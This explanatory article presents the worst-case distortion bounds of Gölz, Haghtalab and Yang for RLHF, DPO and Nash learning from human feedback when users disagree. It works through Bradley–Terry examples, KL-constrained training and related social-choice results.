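# Kunhe Yang and coauthors' distortion bounds for RLHF and DPO

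## What do the bounds measure, and for which training methods?

Developers usually train a chatbot's language model in two rounds. The model first learns to predict text. Then people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, many thousands of times, and the developers use those picks to adjust the model. The usual method for this second round is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular, simpler alternative. Both methods treat the picks as if one person had made them all, but real users disagree. A pick also shows only which response someone preferred, not how much the difference mattered to them.

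In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz of Cornell and Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang of UC Berkeley asked whether such training at least serves users well on average. The paper came out as a preprint in May 2025 and appeared in the main track of NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Yang, then a PhD candidate under Haghtalab, uses tools from machine learning and economics to study the theory of designing and evaluating AI algorithms in strategic settings.

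The bounds measure *distortion*, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained model. For RLHF and DPO, worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to β, a parameter that describes how reliably users pick the response they prefer. It can grow exponentially in β when training has to keep the model close to where it started. How to interpret these bounds depends on the underlying model of users.

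### Users who disagree

Take a single prompt and a finite set of m possible responses. Each user attaches to every response x a utility u(x) between 0 and 1. Users are random draws from a population D, which may contain any mixture of tastes. Once the prompt is fixed, a language model is just a probability distribution π over the responses (a *policy*), and its average utility is

$$\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\mathrm{AvgUtil}(x),\qquad \mathrm{AvgUtil}(x)=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal D}[u(x)].$$

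Nobody gets to see the utilities. The developers only have comparisons. For each one they draw two responses independently from a comparison distribution μ, which gives every response some chance of turning up, and show the pair to a user. That user prefers x to y with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, with a separate model for each user. Gölz and colleagues call β the temperature, although a higher β makes choices *less* random, whereas a higher temperature in physics means more randomness. If a user picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is log 99, or about 4.6. At that β, someone who likes x better than y by only 0.1 picks x about 61% of the time.

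So the noise is useful. People who barely care answer almost at random and people who care a lot answer consistently, which means that frequencies carry some information about intensity. If one person answered every question hundreds of times, the developers could work out that person's utilities, up to an additive constant, and simply choose the best response. But the model allows as little as one answer per user, from users who carry no labels, so there is no hope of sorting them into groups and fitting each group separately. With one answer each, even an infinite number of users reveals only the win rate of each pair,

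$$p(x\succ y)=\mathbb E_{u\sim\mathcal D}\big[\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))\big],$$

and populations with very different utilities can share the same win rates.

### Distortion

A small example shows how this goes wrong. Suppose β is 4.6 and there are two responses, a and b. One user in ten values a at 1 and b at 0. The other nine value a at 0 and b at 0.05. The average utility is then 0.1 for a and 0.045 for b. The first group picks a in 99% of comparisons and the second group picks it in 44.3%, so a wins 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.443, or about 49.8%, of all comparisons. Response b therefore wins narrowly, and a method that gives everyone the winner achieves an average utility of 0.045 when 0.1 was possible, a ratio of 2.2.

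Distortion is the largest such ratio over all the situations a method might face. For a training method f, with β, μ and the number of answers per user held fixed,

$$\mathrm{dist}(f)=\sup\ \limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \frac{U^{*}}{U_n(f)},\qquad U^{*}=\max\big\{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(\pi):\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\tau\big\}.$$

The supremum is taken over every population D, every starting model π_ref and every limit τ on how far training may move from π_ref. The denominator is the expected average utility that f achieves after comparisons from n users. Letting n go to infinity removes sampling error, so more data of the same kind would not reduce the remaining loss. Because of the supremum, distortion is a worst-case measure. A distortion of 10 means that the method loses a factor of 10, or arbitrarily close to it, on some populations, but it doesn't measure how common those populations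 are.

The numerator needs a bit more explanation. π_ref is the *reference policy*, the model as it was before preference training. Developers keep the trained model near it, partly for stability and partly because a model that strays too far tends to exploit errors in the reward it is chasing. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)},$$

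which is 0 when the policies coincide and gets large when π puts its weight on responses that π_ref almost never gives. The number τ caps it. The benchmark is the best policy under the same cap, so nobody blames a method for failing to reach a policy that it had no permission to reach.

Suppose that in the example π_ref gives a and b half the probability each and that τ is 0.37. The cap then lets a policy put at most about 90% of its probability on either response. The best permitted policy puts that 90% on a and has average utility 0.0945. The policy that puts it on b has 0.0505, so the ratio drops to 1.9. With three or more responses, a cap can also make the ratio far worse. If τ is large enough, the cap has no effect, and the benchmark is the response with the highest average utility.

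Gölz and colleagues considered and rejected comparing a method with the best policy at the same KL divergence from π_ref. Under that comparison, a method that always returned π_ref unchanged would score a perfect 1, because its divergence is 0 and π_ref is the only policy at divergence 0.

A ratio also depends on where zero is. In the earlier example, the nine users in ten who hardly care value a at 0 and b at 0.05. If they valued a at 0.9 and b at 0.95 instead, their answers would stay the same, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in utility. But a would have an average utility of 0.91 and b 0.855, so the ratio between them would be 1.06 instead of 2.2. The absolute loss from choosing b is 0.055 in both cases. Large distortions therefore require populations in which the method's output is worth close to nothing to nearly everyone, and comparisons can't show whether a mediocre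 chatbot answer is worth 0 or 0.9. The 0–1 scale also gives β its meaning, because stretching the utilities has the same effect on the answers as raising β.

The concept of distortion is older than language models. In *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) considered software agents that assign an exact utility to each candidate but vote in an election that counts only their rankings, and asked how much social welfare is lost as a result. Voters who rank the candidates the same way submit the same ballot, however strong their preferences are. Gölz and colleagues made the answers noisy, which reveals some information about preference strength, and added the cap around π_ref. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues that Haghtalab also co-wrote, describes the same quantity as a "multiplicative gap".

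### RLHF in two steps

RLHF first condenses all the comparisons into one score per response. It does so by maximum likelihood, on the assumption that a single Bradley–Terry user gave every answer:

$$r=\arg\max_{r\in\mathbb R^m}\ \sum_{\text{comparisons}}\log\sigma\big(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser})\big).$$

There is no β in this formula because the scores absorb it. With only one user, r(x) would be βu(x) plus a constant. With a mixed population, r is not any actual person's utility, and Gölz and colleagues say it represents a "mythical user" whose utility best explains the data. With more than two responses, the fit is also a compromise. Only differences between scores matter, so m responses leave m − 1 numbers to adjust, while there are m(m − 1)/2 win rates to match. For two responses, that's one number and one win rate, so the fit is perfect (though this did not help in the example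 above). For ten responses, it's 9 numbers and 45 win rates.

The next step is to find the policy with the highest expected reward under the cap:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}=\arg\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\tau}\ \mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)].$$

In practice developers rarely set a cap. They charge a price λ for each unit of divergence and maximise

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

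The two versions trace out the same policies. Let π_λ be the best policy at price λ, and call its divergence τ. Any rival π within that cap scores no better on the penalised objective, and rearranging this gives

$$\mathbb E_{\pi_\lambda}[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]\ \ge\ \lambda\big(\tau-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)\ \ge\ 0,$$

so π_λ is also the best policy under the cap τ. In the other direction, expected reward is linear in π and the divergence is convex, and Lagrange duality then supplies, for every cap, a price at which the capped optimum solves the penalised problem. The penalised problem even has an explicit solution:

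$$\pi_\lambda(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\lambda},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At a very high λ this is almost π_ref. As λ falls towards 0, the weight moves to whichever response has the highest reward among those that π_ref ever gives.

The λ that corresponds to a given τ depends on the reward, however. In the two-response example, the fitted rewards of a and b differ by only about 0.01, so RLHF reaches a divergence of 0.37 at a λ of about 0.0045. The ideal policy, which has the same form with AvgUtil in place of r, reaches that divergence at a λ of 0.025. At equal λ, the two policies would be at different distances from π_ref, which is why the definition of distortion uses a cap on divergence.

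### DPO, and the other β

DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly, by minimising

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=-\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{winner})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{winner})}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(\text{loser})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{loser})}\right).$$

If r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), the expression in brackets becomes r(winner) − r(loser), and minimising the loss becomes the maximum-likelihood problem from the first step of RLHF. Solving the definition of r for π gives π(x) = π_ref(x)e^{r(x)/λ}. For an arbitrary reward these values may not add up to 1, but adding a constant to r fixes that without changing any of the differences. So the policy that minimises the DPO loss is π_λ, the policy that penalised RLHF finds at the same λ. This argument also holds when the comparisons come from many users, so Gölz and colleagues can prove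 their bounds for RLHF and apply them to DPO.

Most papers and software libraries write DPO's λ as β, but this is a different parameter from the β in the distortion bounds. DPO's β is a training setting, and raising it keeps the trained policy closer to π_ref. The β in the bounds is a property of the users that no one can set, and their choices are less random when it is higher. Setting DPO's β to 0.1 therefore tells a developer nothing about how much distortion to expect.

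The equivalence holds only if the policy class can represent any distribution over the responses. Otherwise, some rewards have no matching policy, and the substitution works in only one direction. Gölz and colleagues assume that the policy class is this expressive, as is common in this literature, and they also rely on this assumption to treat one prompt at a time.

Real networks have far fewer parameters than there are pairs of prompts and responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then picks the reward closest to the true one among those the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single adjustable number θ, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. It starts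 at θ = 0, where the average reward is 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO has to raise θ to account for the first one's wins, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best of the three. At λ = 2 the average reward falls to about 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward would have lowered θ instead. The example assumes unlimited data and users who all agree, so the loss isn't caused by differences among users and would add to any distortion.

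It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Gopalan and colleagues built a corrected version of DPO, AuxDPO, with extra variables to account for the part of the reward that the network can't express. They trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on one preference dataset and tested it on a different benchmark. DPO lowered accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. They did not include two-stage RLHF in the comparison, so the experiment suggests that the restriction hurts DPO but does not measure how much DPO and RLHF differ.

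*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Zhiqin Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different condition. It argues that the two methods agree only if RLHF's optimal policy favours the response that people prefer, and that a bad enough π_ref can prevent this. Suppose that π_ref gives the preferred response a tenth of the probability of its rival, that the reward gap is 1 and that λ is 1. RLHF multiplies the preferred response's odds by e, from 0.1 to 0.27, so the optimal policy still favours the worse response. But calling this a failure of equivalence seems too strong, at least for the model here, because DPO reaches the same odds with an unrestricted policy class and unlimited noisy comparisons. The example does show that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favours the worse response, but RLHF has the same problem with that reference policy and λ.

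## How much average utility can be lost without a KL constraint?

Without a cap on divergence, training can move all of the probability to any response. RLHF then gives the response with the highest fitted reward, and so does DPO as λ goes to 0. How much worse that response can be than the best one depends partly on the method, but no method can avoid the loss that comes from the comparisons themselves.

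### What one answer per user can't show

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each user gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$F(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

At the earlier β of 4.6, this is 2.34.

A small change to the earlier two-response example shows why. Let 10.45% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, and let the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.05. The groups still pick a in 99% and 44.3% of comparisons, so with the new group sizes a wins 50% overall. Nobody has a preference among the other responses, so those win rates are 50% too. The data are a pile of fair coin flips, and they would look the same if some other response were the special one. Yet a has an average utility of 0.105 and each of the others has 0.045, a ratio of about 2.33. (The ratio reaches 2.34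 if the 0.05 shrinks towards zero and the group sizes change to keep the tie.)

A method can still choose a response at random, which loses only a factor of 1.4 on average when there are two responses. With 100 responses, a random choice almost never selects response a, and the factor is 2.30. This is why the bound needs many responses.

This loss occurs because the sigmoid flattens as the difference in utility grows. Someone in the first group cares 20 times as much about the choice as someone in the second, but has only 8.6 times the weight in the win rate (49 percentage points above an even split, compared with 5.7 below it). Dividing 20 by 8.6 gives the 2.33. If the probability of picking a response rose linearly with the difference in utility, the majority would always favour the response with the higher average utility. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From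 Social Choice Perspectives* that no other curve guarantees this.

F(β) approaches 1 as β goes to 0 and grows like β/2 when β is large, so more average utility can be lost when users answer more reliably. At a very low β, every difference in utility falls on the middle of the sigmoid, which is almost straight, so the probability of picking a response rises almost in proportion to how strongly the user prefers it. At a very high β, a user who prefers x by 0.05 picks it about as reliably as one who prefers it by 1, so the answers reveal the direction of people's preferences but not their strength. At β = 0.1, F(β) is only 1.0008, but users pick the best possible response over the worst just 52.5% of the time, so the developers would need a huge number of comparisons. Distortion doesn't account for this because it assumes unlimited data.

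### Asking the same person again

With two or more comparisons per user, the argument no longer covers every method. Suppose each user in the example compares one response with two others and answers independently both times. Response a wins both comparisons in 27.8% of cases, and any other response does so in 25%, so a method can identify response a. Gölz and colleagues therefore restrict the bound to methods that give a *Condorcet loser*, a response that loses to each of the others by majority, a probability of at most 1/m. Raising the 0.05 very slightly turns response a into a Condorcet loser, so these methods can't give it a probability above 1/m.

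RLHF and many respected voting rules meet this condition. Here, however, the condition rules out the response with the highest average utility.

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculated how many times each user must compare the same two language models on the same task for developers to rank the models by average utility. If the closest two models differ by Δ in average utility, the required number of comparisons, d, grows like log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on that rate.

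With d answers per user, the data determine only the population averages of p, p² and so on up to p^d, where p is a user's probability of picking the first model. The difference in average utility between the two models is the average of log(p/(1 − p))/β. This is not a polynomial in p, so for every d there are two populations that have the same d averages but differ in which model has the higher average utility.

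The obvious method does much worse than log(1/Δ). It estimates each user's utility difference by maximum likelihood, limits the estimate to the possible range from −1 to 1, and averages over users. The limit cuts off overestimates of strong preferences but leaves the underestimates, so strong preferences come out too weak, and the method can need about 1/Δ² repeats. Aiyer and Shao's better methods include two that use the series

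$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{p^k-(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here p^k is the chance that the first model wins k times in a row, so d answers are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias. The missing terms shrink exponentially with d. In the example with β = 4.6, one answer per user gives the strong preference 8.6 times the weight of the weak one, as before. By the series, ten answers raise this to about 12, which is still short of 20 but enough to put a ahead.

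One of the methods draws the number of repeats at random for each user. It needs only a constant number on average (between 1 and 2.24 in one set of simulations), but a few users have to answer many more times.

All of this requires users to make a fresh judgment each time. Someone who remembers their last answer will probably repeat it, which adds no information. Asking each person about different pairs may be more practical. Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person reveal the full distribution of tastes, but these results, unlike Aiyer and Shao's, rely on assumptions about how utilities depend on known features of the responses.

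### RLHF picks the Borda winner

RLHF does not even achieve F(β). To see why, it helps to know which response gets the highest fitted reward. The *Borda score* of a response is the share of its comparisons that it wins against opponents drawn from μ:

$$B(x)=\sum_y \mu(y)\,p(x\succ y).$$

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the fitted reward ranks responses in exactly this order. They assumed that all pairs are equally likely, but the argument works for any μ. At the maximum of the likelihood, the derivative with respect to each r(x) is zero, which gives

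$$\sum_y \mu(y)\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big)=B(x).$$

So the fit makes each response's predicted share of wins equal its actual share. The predicted share increases with r(x), and it is the same function of r(x) for every response because all responses face the same mix of opponents. A higher Borda score therefore always goes with a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo.

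Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot for college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward for mentioning the grant therefore falls, so the chatbot mentions it less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who depend on the information.

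### Bounds on the loss

To limit the damage, Gölz and colleagues replace the sigmoid with straight lines. Write A(x) for AvgUtil(x) and s for σ(β) − 1/2. Their linearization lemma states that, for any two responses,

$$s\,A(x)-\tfrac{\beta}{4}A(y)\ \le\ p(x\succ y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{4}A(x)-s\,A(y).$$

The steepest slope of the choice curve is β/4, at a utility difference of zero, and s is the curve's average slope between differences of 0 and 1. If a user prefers x by some amount t, the probability of picking x exceeds 1/2 by at least st and at most βt/4. The same bounds apply to the probability of picking y for users who prefer y. Since utilities are never negative, the upper bound still holds when all of x's utility is multiplied by β/4 and all of y's by s. At β = 4.6, β/4 is 1.15 and s is 0.49, and their ratio is exactly F(β).

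If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the lemma gives A(y) ≤ F(β)A(x). So with only two responses, choosing the one the majority prefers loses at most a factor of F(β) of average utility.

With more responses, RLHF needs the lemma twice. Let w be the Borda winner, x\* the response with the highest average utility, and A(μ) the average utility of an opponent drawn from μ. Borda scores average 1/2 under μ, so w scores at least 1/2, and the lemma gives

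$$A(\mu)\le F(\beta)\,A(w).$$

Also, w scores at least as high as x\*. Applying the upper bound to w and the lower bound to x\* gives

$$A(x^*)\le F(\beta)\,A(w)+\big(F(\beta)-1\big)A(\mu).$$

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives A(x\*) ≤ F(β)²A(w). So the distortion of RLHF without a KL constraint is at most F(β)², which grows like β²/4.

Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered this bound for large β to 2F(β), which is smaller than F(β)² once β is above about 3.8. They compare w and x\* with a common baseline, a response that everyone values at 0. Against any opponent y, w's win rate is at most βA(w)/4 above the baseline's, and x\*'s win rate is at least s(A(x\*) − A(y)) above the baseline's. Since w has the higher Borda score, A(x\*) − A(μ) is at most F(β)A(w). Adding the first inequality above to this gives the new bound.

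For a lower bound, Gölz and colleagues need only three responses. Here is a version of their construction with β at 4.6:

| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.45% | 0.57 | 1 | 0 |
| 8.07% | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 81.48% | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.140 | 0.105 | 0.045 |

Response a ties with b, and b ties with c. If the last group values c at slightly more than 0.05, c beats b. Suppose μ gives b nearly all the weight. A response's Borda score is then approximately its win rate against b, so c wins even though a has about 3.1 times its average utility. In a direct comparison, a would beat c 53.8% of the time, but the developers rarely collect comparisons between the two.

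A lopsided μ can arise unintentionally, since many paraphrases of b in the pool of responses have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models tend to give the same answer in many wordings.

At a higher β, the first group can value a almost as much as b and still pick b nearly every time. Response a then gives almost full utility to the first two groups, which are about equally large, so its average utility is nearly twice that of b. The average utility of b is up to F(β) times that of c. The lower bound is therefore (1 − o(1))β, where o(1) goes to zero as β grows. Since 2F(β) also approaches β, the worst case for RLHF is now known almost exactly when β is large. It is about β, or twice the loss that no method can avoid.

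For β = 4.6, the formulas of Gölz and colleagues put RLHF's worst case between about 3.15 and 5.50, and Alipour and Goyal's result lowers the upper end to 4.69. Neither paper reports these figures, which are calculated from the formulas. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) attains the best possible guarantee, 2.34. Some of the difference arises because RLHF always gives a single response, whereas NLHF can randomise. Alipour and Goyal show that any method that uses win rates rounded to a fixed precision to pick one response has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large.

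Developers sometimes collect several answers on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting a reward to these labels ranks responses by how many others they beat, which is Copeland's voting rule. Copeland ignores the margins of victory, but Alipour and Goyal prove that it has the same upper bound of 2F(β) and a lower bound that also approaches β.

### When the pairs are not independent

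The upper bounds for RLHF rely on every response being compared against the same mix of other responses. If some pairs are compared far more often than independent draws would produce, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of β.

Gölz and colleagues prove this with a chain of responses and three equally large groups of users. With β = 5, suppose all three groups value the first response at 1/3, while the second is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two. The first group picks the second response in 15.9% of comparisons and the other two pick it in 68.4%, so it wins 50.9% overall, even though its average utility is 0.325, compared with 0.333 for the first response.

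The next response again takes all the utility from whichever group is now best off and gives each of the other groups a bit less than half of that amount. This is just enough to win a majority. Repeating this step lowers average utility to 0.305 and then to 0.265, and a long enough chain brings it as close to zero as one likes.

Suppose that nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain. There are only m − 1 such pairs, and the reward model has the same number of free parameters, so it can match their win rates almost perfectly. Each response beats the one before it, so the fitted reward rises at every step, and RLHF chooses the last and worst response. The first response would win about 84% of comparisons with a nearly worthless one, but almost nobody compares the two. Utility falls slowly along the chain because the steps shrink as the utilities do. At β = 5, a distortion of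 10 requires a chain of roughly 200 responses.

### Chatbot Arena

Gölz and colleagues also apply these results to Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. Its leaderboard fits a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes, just as RLHF does. Even with independent pairs, the top-ranked model could therefore have an average utility about β times lower than another model on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and if this makes the pairs dependent, the loss could be larger. Gölz and colleagues did not estimate how far the actual ranking is off. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, which leaves little chance to correct the ranking using repeated votes from the same user.

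## Why can a KL constraint make the loss exponential?

Without a KL constraint, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows roughly in proportion to β. Gölz and colleagues prove that with a constraint it can grow exponentially, using an example with only three responses. In this example, RLHF ranks the best response first but puts the other two in the wrong order, and the constraint rules out the best one.

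### Three responses and a tiny minority

The population consists of two groups. A tiny minority values response b at 1 and everything else at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 1/β and b at 0. The minority's share is 10/(10 + e^β), which shrinks like e^−β as β grows. (The proof sketch in the main text of the paper has e^β here, which is a misprint.) Gölz and colleagues state only how fast the loss grows, so the figures below are calculations from their construction. At β = 10, the population looks like this:

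| Share of users | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 99.955% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.100 | 0.00045 | 0.9995 |

Almost everyone wants c. Response a is a poor substitute for it, and b is useless to nearly all users.

The comparison distribution μ gives c nearly all the weight, so a and b are almost always compared with c and rarely with each other. The reference policy almost never gives c and splits the rest of its probability evenly between a and b. In the full proof, μ is uniform and c stands for many equally good responses (at least 88,106 at β = 10), which has the same effect.

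### Why b gets a higher reward than a

RLHF's fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, and here a response's Borda score is almost entirely its win rate against c. These are the win rates at β = 10:

| Comparison | Minority | Majority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| b beats c | 99.995% | 0.0045% | 0.050% |
| a beats c | 50% | 0.0123% | 0.035% |
| a beats b | 0.0045% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Both a and b lose to c nearly every time. The majority picks a over c slightly more often than it picks b over c, which raises a's win rate by about 0.008 percentage points relative to b's. The minority almost always picks b over c, but it has no preference between a and c, so it picks a only half the time. Although the minority is small, this raises b's win rate by 0.023 percentage points relative to a's. So b gets the higher Borda score and reward.

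The majority's preference for a over b has so little effect because the sigmoid is almost flat at its ends. With a utility difference of 0.1, a wins 73% of the majority's direct comparisons with b. Against c, the same difference only raises the win rate from 0.0045% for b to 0.0123% for a. Each time β rises by 1, this small effect shrinks by a factor of about e, so a minority about e times smaller can still outweigh it. The average utility of b equals the minority's share, so it falls exponentially, while the average utility of a falls only like 1/β, and the ratio of a's average utility to b's therefore grows exponentially.

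If μ gives c almost all the weight, b's fitted reward exceeds a's by about 0.35. The reward model then predicts that b beats a in 59% of comparisons, although a actually wins 73%. No choice of rewards matches all three win rates. Maximum likelihood fits the one between a and b poorly because that pair hardly ever appears in the data, so an error there barely lowers the likelihood.

### Why RLHF then gives b

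The proof sets the cap τ at 1. A policy that always gives a has a divergence of about log 2, or 0.69, and so does one that always gives b. Both are within the cap. Giving c is much more expensive. If π_ref gives c with probability ε, a policy that gives it with probability π(c) has a term π(c) log(π(c)/ε) in its divergence, and for any fixed π(c) this grows without limit as ε goes to 0. Since t log t is never below −1/e, every policy within the cap satisfies

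$$\pi(c)\,\log\frac1\varepsilon\ \le\ 1+\frac2e\ <\ 2.$$

If ε is small enough, the policy can't put more than a negligible probability on c, though ε has to be extremely small for this. It can still divide its probability between a and b in any proportion.

If the reward of c is set to 0, the reward of b is about −7.60 and that of a is about −7.96. Since always giving b is allowed, RLHF's policy must have an expected reward of at least −7.60. Each unit of probability moved from b to a lowers the expected reward by 0.35, and each unit moved from b to c raises it by 7.60, so RLHF can give a at most about 21 times the probability of c. As the probability of c goes to 0, so does that of a, and the probability of b approaches 1.

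RLHF's policy therefore has an average utility of about 0.00045. The best policy under the same cap gives *a* almost every time and has an average utility of about 0.100, so the ratio is about 220. DPO finds the same policies as RLHF, so its ratio is the same.

### How large is the loss?

For the construction in the proof, the ratio is

$$\frac{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(a)}{\mathrm{AvgUtil}(b)}=\frac{e^\beta}{10\,\beta}.$$

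At β = 10, users pick the worst possible response over the best one only about once in 22,000 comparisons. At the earlier β of 4.6, they do so 1% of the time, and the ratio is about 2.2, which is less than the 2.34 that no method can avoid.

However, the minority doesn't need to be this large for b to get the higher reward. At β = 4.6 its share is 9.2%, but a share just above 3.3% would be enough, and the ratio would then be about 6.4. Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion at this β is at most 4.69, so the constraint makes the worst case worse even at this β. Lowering the majority's utility for a raises the ratio further, but it approaches 10.8 only as the average utility of a goes to 0.

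The absolute loss is small even though the ratio is large. At β = 10, users lose about 0.1 on average on the 0–1 scale when they get b instead of a. They lose another 0.9 because the cap rules out c, but distortion doesn't include this loss.

### Why the same error is harmless without the cap

If RLHF could choose c, the order of a and b would not matter. RLHF would choose c every time because it has by far the highest reward, and c is also the best possible choice, with an average utility of 0.9995. The fitted rewards are the same in both cases.

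Without a cap, RLHF always gives a response that wins at least half of its comparisons, which limits the loss. With a cap, RLHF may have to choose among responses that lose nearly all their comparisons, and a slightly higher Borda score is then very weak evidence about average utility. RLHF must also rank these weak responses correctly. The sizes of reward differences also matter, because RLHF has to decide which gains in reward are worth the divergence. Gölz and colleagues call this a major technical difficulty in analysing RLHF under a cap.

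### The same cap without a reward model

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids exponential loss with the same users and the same KL cap, so disagreement among users and the cap are not enough to cause it. Munos, Valko and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed NLHF in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer the first.

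The preference model makes it possible to compare whole policies. Draw one response from π and one from a rival policy π′, and let

$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{x,y}\pi(x)\,\pi'(y)\,p(x\succ y)$$

be the probability that a random user prefers the response from π. Now imagine a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win this comparison. Gölz and colleagues put both players under the same cap. If 𝓑 is the set of policies whose divergence from π_ref is at most τ, NLHF chooses

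$$\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}}\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\mathcal B}\ \min_{\pi'\in\mathcal B}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The rival can always copy π and win half the time, so no policy can guarantee more than 1/2. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees 1/2, because 𝓑 is closed and convex and P is linear in each player's policy. NLHF outputs such a policy, so no permitted rival beats it on average. If both players choose this policy, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium.

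The bound on distortion follows in a few lines. Let π\* be the permitted policy with the highest average utility. It is one of the possible rivals, so π_NLHF wins at least half of its comparisons with it. The linearization lemma, averaged over the responses of both policies, then gives

$$0\ \le\ P(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}}\succ\pi^*)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,A(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})-s\,A(\pi^*),$$

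where A is average utility and s is σ(β) − 1/2, as before. Rearranging this gives

$$A(\pi^*)\ \le\ \frac{\beta}{4s}\,A(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}})=F(\beta)\,A(\pi_{\mathrm{NLHF}}).$$

So the distortion of NLHF is at most F(β), the loss that no method can avoid when each user answers once. The proof doesn't use μ, and it uses π_ref and τ only to define 𝓑, so the bound holds for any choice of the three. It would also hold for any other closed, convex constraint on the policy. At β = 10, F(β) is about 5.0, but in the example the ratio for NLHF is close to 1, because response a beats b in 73% of comparisons and NLHF therefore gives a almost every time.

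But the amount of data NLHF needs still depends on μ. At β = 10, b gets a higher reward than a only if the two together have at most about 0.065% of the weight in μ. Even at that limit, only about one comparison in 4.8 million is between a and b. RLHF would also need a lot of data to settle its ranking, which depends on the difference between win rates of 0.050% and 0.035%.

The guarantee also covers NLHF with a KL penalty, where each player's payoff is reduced by λ times their own policy's divergence from π_ref. As with RLHF, the resulting policy also solves the problem in which divergence is capped at the level that policy reaches. Its average utility is therefore within a factor of F(β) of that of the best policy no further from π_ref. This guarantee is weak when λ is very high, because both the resulting policy and the policy it is compared with stay close to π_ref.

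### What a single score leaves out

A response's fitted reward depends on which responses it was compared with, as well as on what users think of it. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model largely avoids this because it takes both responses in a comparison as input. If μ gave each of the three responses in the example a third of the weight, a would get the higher reward even though users' preferences hadn't changed, and its win rate against b would still be 73.1%.

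Win rates can also contain cycles, in which a majority prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if there is no such cycle. They also prove that if at least three people draw their rankings at random, and every ranking is possible, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. Real preferences are probably more orderly, since hardly anyone prefers gibberish to a sensible answer.

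The example has no cycle, however. Majorities prefer c to a, c to b, and a to b, so scores that rank c first, a second and b third would agree with every majority. Maximum likelihood doesn't produce such scores, because it fits the frequent comparisons with c at the expense of the rare ones between a and b. RLHF's loss can therefore be exponential even when majority preferences contain no cycle.

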